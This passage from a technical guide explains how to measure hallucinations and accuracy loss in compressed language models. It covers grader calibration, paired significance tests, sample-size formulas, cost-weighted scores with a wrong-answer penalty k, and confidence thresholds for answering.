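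| Detector, model and questions | AUROC with word-overlap labels | AUROC with language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 |

The paper's 45.9% drop in the top row is the change divided by the lower figure. Measured from 0.852, the drop is 31%. The bottom row shows that better labels can also raise a detector's score.

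Answer length alone predicted the language-model grader's labels fairly well, with longer answers more often labelled wrong. When the prompt included five example answers, ranking answers from longest to shortest gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for perplexity. These labels cannot show whether long answers contain more errors or the grader is harsher on them. The grader's "wrong" category also included refusals.

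A grader's accuracy may vary with answer length, which matters here because compression often changes how long a model's answers are. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders that judged whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The graders recognized 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% in the longest third. The paper cautions that length may not be the cause. A team testing a compressed model can check its own grader by comparing human and automatic labels separately for short and long answers.

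### Hand-labelling a sample from each model

To measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade a random sample of each model's answers. The team should mix the samples, remove the models' names and hide the automatic grades, so that the labellers don't expect more errors from a compressed model. Two people should label each answer separately, then resolve any disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the estimates measure the grader's agreement with the labellers, not with the truth.

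The sample must include every model because one correction may not suit them all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions whose answers were known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the difference estimated from labels assigned by another model, Mistral Large.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
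|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separately for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11, which is also why the separate corrections gave such a wide interval. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model and the difference between models, and making weaker claims if the denominator is small or the difference is large.

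PPI++ avoids the division. It starts from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it for how typical that sample was:

estimated rate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find 17% of the sampled answers wrong, while the grader flags 19% of the sample and 20% of all the answers. The sample was slightly easier than the whole set, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises by one point to 18%. Software usually chooses λ to minimize the margin of error. If the grader is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the hand labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, so it does not fully correct for a very poor grader.

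#### The margin of a corrected rate

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw rate appears to be, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues' 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × v(1 − v)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + v − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n answers, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and v the specificity. The hand-labelled sample contains m₁ wrong answers and m₀ others. The table uses the example with a specificity of 0.95 and a random hand-labelled sample of 200, about 35 of them wrong.

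| Illustrative method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Raw grader labels on 1,000 answers | ±2.5 points, but around the wrong rate |
| 200 hand labels alone | ±5.3 points |
| Correction formula | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±3.6 points |

The formula's estimate is barely more precise than one from the hand labels alone, even with a fairly good grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for their corrected estimate to beat hand labels alone. On another benchmark, one grader was accurate enough.

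### Paired comparisons

Even if the grader made no mistakes, a different set of 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different result. Model B answered 46% correctly and the original model 50%. If the team treats these as two independent samples, the four-point drop has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, which removes much of that uncertainty. The earlier transition table shows that Model B lost 80 right answers and gained 40. The other 880 questions do not affect the difference. For L losses and G gains among N questions, the paired margin is:

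95% margin = 1.96 × √(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N

This gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the fall is probably between 1.9 and 6.1 points. The same method works for wrong answers, by counting new and removed wrong answers instead.

| Illustrative comparison with the original | Changes | Difference | Paired margin | Margin if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, right answers | 80 lost, 40 gained | −4 points | ±2.1 | ±4.4 |
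| Model B, wrong answers | 125 new, 45 removed | +8 points | ±2.5 | ±4.0 |
| Model A, wrong answers | 100 new, 70 removed | +3 points | ±2.5 | ±3.9 |

The independent calculation would also miss Model A's increase in wrong answers.

#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test measures how unlikely the imbalance between losses and gains would be if compression had done no net harm. Each of Model B's 120 changes would then be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 80 or more losses would be about 2 in 10,000.

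Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this test to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. On about 25,000 questions, storing the KV cache and computing attention at 8 bits lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points. By McNemar's test, a fall that large had about a 2 in 100,000 probability of occurring by chance. This version changed 9.0% of the scores. Another 8-bit version changed almost as many, 8.7%, but its accuracy did not fall because at least as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

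Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model, but the evidence for this is weaker. They combined results from several benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three gave a probability below 5%, a rule that could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time. For this model, the probabilities were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%.

#### The paired bootstrap

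McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no result for each question, so it doesn't work for scores such as claim precision or the hallucination rate, whose denominator differs between models. For these, the team can use the paired bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' grades for each one. It then calculates the difference in the score and repeats the process, often 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

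Model A's hallucination rate was ten points below the original's, and the bootstrap would give a margin of about four points, so the fall is statistically significant. Yet Model A gives fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the original. A significance test can rule out chance as the cause of the fall, but it can't show whether the score measures what users need.

The program should draw related questions together. If the team asks about each fact in ten ways, the program should draw all ten questions as a group, and for biographies it should draw all the claims from a request as a group. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that ignoring such groups shrank the standard error on one reading test to about a third of its correct size.

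#### Rechecking the changed answers

The paired margin does not include grading errors, which could be larger than the 2.1 points for Model B. The team can reduce these errors with little work by regrading both models' answers to the 120 questions that changed. The grader may also have missed changes among the other 880, so the team should check a random tenth of those and count each missed change as ten. Ameur and colleagues also weight each checked answer by how likely it was to be selected. In their simulation of four systems, a shared correction was off by as much as 24.5 points, while estimates that used random hand checks were off by less than 0.3 points on average.

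### Keeping the comparison fair

Both models should receive the same prompts, token limits and decoding settings, and run in the same software on the same hardware. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning an unchanged model, or changing only its software or hardware, altered 1.3–2.8% of the scores. One 4-bit model appeared to lose 39 points but lost much less when they ran it in different software, which suggests a bug.

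In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) sampled the original model twice on every prompt. The true average difference between the two samples is zero, so any clear difference would reveal a fault in the grading or analysis. Kaplan also used exact speculative decoding as a control, which exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like effects of compression.

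Random sampling adds noise too. Kaplan's original model, run twice on 40 difficult mathematics and coding problems, got the same result both times on only 31. The team can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the grades. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because the team would then be testing the model at a different temperature from the one users will have.

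Compression can also involve chance. Many quantization methods use a small random sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and a different sample produces a different compressed model. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), four 2-bit versions of Mistral-7B, made with the same method but different random seeds, averaged between 42.5% and 45.0% accuracy. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports less variation at 3.5 to 3.75 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds.

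The team can test just one compressed file if that is the file it will deploy, but it needs several files from each compression method to claim that one method is better than another. *MatGPTQ* (2026), for example, averages results over three separately quantized models.

### How many questions to ask

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the change and on how many answers flip in either direction. Miller's formula simplifies, for one answer per question, to approximately:

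number of questions = 7.85 × share of answers that flip / (change to detect)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of answers that flip | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 250 |
| 12%, as for Model B | 9,400 | 2,400 | 590 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |

With 1,000 questions, the team can reliably detect a change of about 3 points if 12% of the answers flip. To detect a 1-point change, the team would need about 9,400 questions, or about 39,000 if it ignored the pairing.

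Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Without those, the test still contained 86–89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. But the remaining questions no longer give a normal accuracy score, and dropping the others could hide damage to facts the original model knew well.

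The team should decide on the number of questions in advance. If it checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look decisive, ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues that recalculated 95% intervals after every result, the intervals all contained the true values from start to finish in only 53.5% of trials.

A test that finds no significant change does not show that the models are equivalent, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Kaplan sets the largest acceptable difference beforehand and calls two models equivalent only if the whole 90% interval falls within that limit. Suppose another compressed model loses 45 right answers and gains 40, giving an interval from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 1.0. The team could call this model equivalent to the original if it had set the limit at 3 points, but not at 1 point.

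### Correcting for many comparisons

Each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if compression changed nothing. A team that tests several compressed models on many subjects can easily reach 20 comparisons.

Holm's method, which Amatya and colleagues used, limits the overall risk of a false positive to 5%. The team sorts the probabilities from its tests, known as p-values, from smallest to largest. With six tests, it compares the smallest with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones do not count as significant.

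In the illustrative example, the team runs two tests on each of the three compressed models, one comparing its right answers with the original's and one comparing its wrong answers. Five of the six p-values are below 0.1%. The largest, 2.6%, is for Model A's increase in wrong answers. Holm's method compares it with 5%, so it still counts as significant. If the team had tested only the subject where Model A looked worst, no correction could have made up for that choice. The team should therefore choose its main comparisons before looking at the results and report all of them.

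## Choosing what to report and deciding

The tests so far produce dozens of figures for each model, but the team still has to choose one model. A single score can help if its weights reflect how serious a wrong answer is in the application.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Choosing a model requires ranking the candidates, and a table of several measures rarely gives a single ranking. Model A, for example, ranks above Model B on some measures and below it on others. Someone who already prefers one model can quote only the measures that favour it.

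In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) similarly object that plots of accuracy against price cannot rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one. They ask whoever deploys a model to assign a monetary cost to each error, unanswered question and delay, then compare models by total cost.

For short answers, one such judgement is enough. If c is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers, and k the cost of a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one, then:

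score = c − kW

Setting k to 0 ranks models by accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives the net score. Unanswered questions count as zero, so a model with a negative score scores lower than one that answers nothing. A model scores zero when k equals c / W. The table gives scores per 100 questions, based on the earlier test of 1,000 questions.

| Illustrative model | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 4 | Break-even k (approximate 95% interval) |
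|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 | −50 | 2.00 (1.7 to 2.3) |
| Model A | 16 | 2 | −12 | −82 | 1.07 (0.9 to 1.3) |
| Model B | 29.5 | 13 | −3.5 | −86 | 1.39 (1.2 to 1.6) |
| Model C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.00 (0.9 to 4.3) |

The original is worth using while k is below 2, Model B while k is below 1.39, and Model A while k is below 1.07. Although Model A's hallucination rate is 21 points lower than Model B's, Model A scores higher only when k passes 3.2. At that point both score about −60, and the team would do better to show users no answers.

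The original beats Models A and B at every k because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Only savings in money, memory or time could justify replacing it. Model C has the same break-even point as the original but only one twenty-fifth of its score, so the break-even point alone cannot rank models.

To set k, the team measures the gain from a right answer and the cost of a wrong one against what happens when the model declines. Suppose a staff member answers each declined question at a cost of $4, and a wrong answer costs the business $10. A right answer then saves $4, and a wrong one costs $6 more than a refusal, so k is 6/4, or 1.5. For 100 questions, using only staff would cost $400. Errors and staff time together would cost $350 with the original model, $414 with Model B and $448 with Model A.

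Model B would therefore have to save 64 cents per question in running costs to match the original. Zellinger and Thomson put the running cost of leading reasoning models in 2025 at 1 to 10 cents per question, so compression could not save that much. If a wrong answer cost 10 cents and a staff answer 4 cents, k would still be 1.5, but a saving of 0.64 cents would be enough.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organizations automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because errors cost more than computing. Their tests covered only mathematics problems. The advice also doesn't help a team whose original model is too large for the device it must run on.

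Estimates of k are rough. In Zellinger and Thomson's worked example, they put the cost of an error in medical diagnosis at about $1,000, but their calculation gives $333 and counts only malpractice payouts, not harm to patients. They recommend checking which model is best across a range of costs, because it is often the same one. In the illustrative example, the ranking stays original, Model B, Model A for every k below 3.2, so a rough estimate is enough to rank the models. Deciding whether Model B is better than silence requires a more precise estimate.

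### Confidence thresholds

The same k also tells a model when to answer. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering adds p − k(1 − p) to the score on average. This is positive when p is above k / (1 + k). Calling that threshold t and rearranging gives:

k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% corresponds to a k of 1, 75% to 3, and 90% to 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold t and the penalty for a mistake in the test question, and telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. (The paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) had already used prompts that state the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal.

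Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so those nine reward guessing. If a test states how confident a model should be before answering, one model could in principle score best at every confidence threshold, by guessing when the penalty for mistakes is small and declining to answer when it is large.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rescaled version of the same score, which shows what a model needs to beat silence:

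score per question × (1 − t) = share of questions attempted × (accuracy on attempted questions − t)

The right-hand side is positive only if accuracy on attempted questions exceeds the threshold. The original model's accuracy of 67% is above a threshold of 60% but below one of 75%.

#### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on four leading models of the time, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models generally declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

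The same paper shows how much a stated k can change a ranking. With ordinary prompts, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but on c − kW it leads only if k is below about 0.08, meaning that a dozen wrong answers subtract less from the score than one right answer adds.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models answered nearly every question even when told of penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The researchers then discarded the answers in which a model's stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, this raised the scores of all ten models reported. But none rose above zero, so the models still overstated their confidence too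 much for this filtering to make answering worthwhile.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an intermediate result. Google's Gemma 27B declined more often as the instructed threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. Differences in the models, questions and prompts may explain why these studies disagree about how far models adjust. Both studies with high penalties found that models answered too often.

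Training can make a model more responsive to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. That method sampled several answers to each question and divided their rewards by how much those rewards varied. When the sample contained only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and refusals, this division cancelled out the size of the penalty. The model therefore received much the same signal at every threshold.

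He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the most extreme penalties. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-weight model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, though its accuracy still fell short of the 90% requested.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and the harm from a mistake varies from one question to the next. The team should therefore choose k for its application and apply it to the answers models give under the prompt it will deploy. If that prompt states a threshold, the team should test the original and each compressed model at several thresholds, because compression could make a model respond less to the threshold.

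### Composites with arbitrary weights

Not every single score makes the trade-off explicit. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, combines three measures into a "HalluScore", which is unrelated to the benchmark of that name:

HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × s^0.3 × (1 − f)^0.3

Here e is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, s is the average similarity in meaning between the answer's sentences, and f is the share of claims with no traceable source. Cherif gives factual errors the largest weight, calling them the "most directly actionable signal", but also says the weights balance the three components equally.

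The weights imply trade-offs that few users would accept. The share of false claims can rise from 13% to 30% without changing the score if the similarity between sentences also rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A model could offset many more errors by repeating itself. The formula also has no clear value for "I don't know", which contains no claims.

Cherif tested the score on answers from four small models and found a correlation of 0.103 with an automatic measure of answer quality, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality. Before Cherif reversed the direction of some component scores, the correlation was −0.208, so better answers tended to score lower. Cherif calls the 0.103 correlation statistically significant, but the held-out test set should contain about 180 answers. In a sample of that size, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six.

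Choosing k is also a judgement, but people can base it on their experience with the application, which they can't do when choosing an exponent of 0.3 for sentence similarity. A product manager, for example, can say whether one wrong answer does more harm than two right ones do good.

### The minimum report

A score based on k still doesn't show where the errors come from, so the team should publish the underlying figures with it. The table shows a minimum report for Model A, using the earlier illustrative results.

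| Measure (illustrative) | Original | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, out of 1,000 | 500 right, 250 wrong, 250 unanswered | 300 right, 280 wrong, 420 unanswered |
| Original's right answers lost | Not applicable | 60 to falsehood, 160 to silence |
| Fabrication test | Accepted 20% of invented items, declined 4% of real ones | Accepted 12% of invented items, declined 40% of real ones |
| Biography of Marie Curie | 40 claims, 75% precision, 72% coverage | 12 claims, 83% precision, 32% coverage |
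| No document, out of 200 | 100 right, 50 wrong | 60 right, 56 wrong |
| Right document, out of 200 | 190 right, 6 wrong | 184 right, 8 wrong |
| Change in right short answers | Not applicable | −20 points, ±2.8 |
| Change in wrong short answers | Not applicable | +3 points, ±2.5 |

Model A accepts fewer invented items and has higher claim precision, but these results would mislead if reported without the figures beside them. A full evaluation would use results from many requests instead of the single biography.

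The team should also report the grader's sensitivity and specificity on a hand-labelled sample of answers from each model, along with the size of each sample. They should count blank and truncated answers separately. They should state the value or range of k, the prompt, the software and the exact compressed file so that others can repeat the test.

Terven and colleagues show why a report should include both the score and the figures behind it. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to show, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. They chose the thresholds and main comparisons in advance, calculated paired intervals, and had people review a sample of the grades.

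On TriviaQA, the new component raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat the filter on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, but its score there remained below zero, so answering no questions would have scored higher. Reporting only the improvement over the filter could have led readers to miss this.

### Matching the measures to the use

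#### An assistant without search

An assistant without search depends on what the model can recall, so the main measure should be c − kW on questions like those users will ask. The team should add the fabrication test, with matched real items, because users will sometimes ask about things that do not exist. If the assistant writes long answers, the team also needs to measure claim precision, coverage and length.

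In the illustrative example, the original model is the best choice for this use, and Model B is the better of the two plausible substitutes. Model A might do better with a prompt that encourages it to answer.

#### A document summarizer

For a summarizer, scores on questions asked without a document matter little. The team should measure faithfulness and coverage on documents as long as the ones users will supply, including some that lack an expected fact.

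Model A could be a good candidate here despite its poor recall, because it reads almost as well as the original. Model C is a poor candidate because it loses evidence from the cache.

#### A system that passes on doubtful questions

Some systems send a question to a larger model when a smaller one declines it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that refusals can be a useful signal for this. The team therefore needs to know which questions the small model declines and whether the larger model can answer them.

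The transition tables already contain this information if the original serves as the larger model. Of the 420 questions Model A declined, the original got 160 right and 58 wrong. Of the 210 Model B declined, the original got 20 right and 20 wrong.

| Illustrative system | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Questions sent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alone | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
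| Model A, then original | 460 | 338 | 202 | 420 |
| Model B, then original | 480 | 350 | 170 | 210 |

With k at 1, passing declined questions to the original model raises Model A's score from 2 to 12.2 per 100 questions, because the original can answer many of them. Model B's score stays at 13. Both systems still score well below the original alone, which scores 25, because the small models answer some questions wrongly instead of passing them on. The number of these wrong answers is therefore the most important measure for this use.

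Zellinger and Thomson found something similar on difficult mathematics problems. If delay cost nothing, a large model alone usually beat a two-model system once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a system that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which did comparatively poorly on its own but was better at detecting its own wrong answers, and so at handing those questions to the second model. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have biased the results in its favor, although Zellinger and Thomson expect the effect to be small.

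### Making the decision

The order of the steps matters because a team that sees the results first can choose the penalties and limits that favour the model it already prefers.

1. Describe the use, including what happens when the model declines, and write down a range for k. Set the largest loss of quality that the savings from compression could justify.
2. Run the original twice to measure ordinary variation, then check each compressed model for blank, truncated or badly formatted answers. Fix any software faults before going further.
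3. Ask every model the same short questions and make the transition tables. If one model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another, it is better on this test at every k.
4. Calculate c − kW at both ends of the range. Reject a model that scores below zero throughout, unless a different prompt or a confidence filter can raise its score.
5. Run the tests that match the use, with the prompts, document lengths and search tools that users will have.
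6. Check the grader against hand labels, regrade the answers that changed, and calculate paired intervals.
7. Compare the remaining loss of quality with the savings. If the best choice changes within the range for k, estimate k more carefully or try gentler compression.

Suppose the team wants an assistant without search and sets k between 0.5 and 1. Model B scores 8 to 12 points below the original per 100 questions, and Model A scores lower than Model B throughout that range. The team should choose Model B only if the savings from compression per 100 questions are worth more than 8 to 12 right answers. It should repeat the test if it later changes the prompt, the software or the compressed file.

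### When one figure is enough

Accuracy alone can rank models that attempt the same number of questions. If each attempts M questions and no answer is partly correct, W equals M − c, and the score becomes:

c − k(M − c) = (1 + k)c − kM

The model with the most right answers then has the highest score at every k. This is true of multiple-choice tests that require every model to answer every question, and approximately true when models decline nearly the same share of questions.

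A single figure can also help the team discard weak candidates with little testing. Perplexity is good enough for comparing settings of one quantization method on one model, and a short accuracy test can reveal a badly damaged version. The hallucination rate is poor for screening. In the illustrative test, a team using a 50% cut-off would reject Model B and accept Model C, which answered 20 of 1,000 questions correctly.
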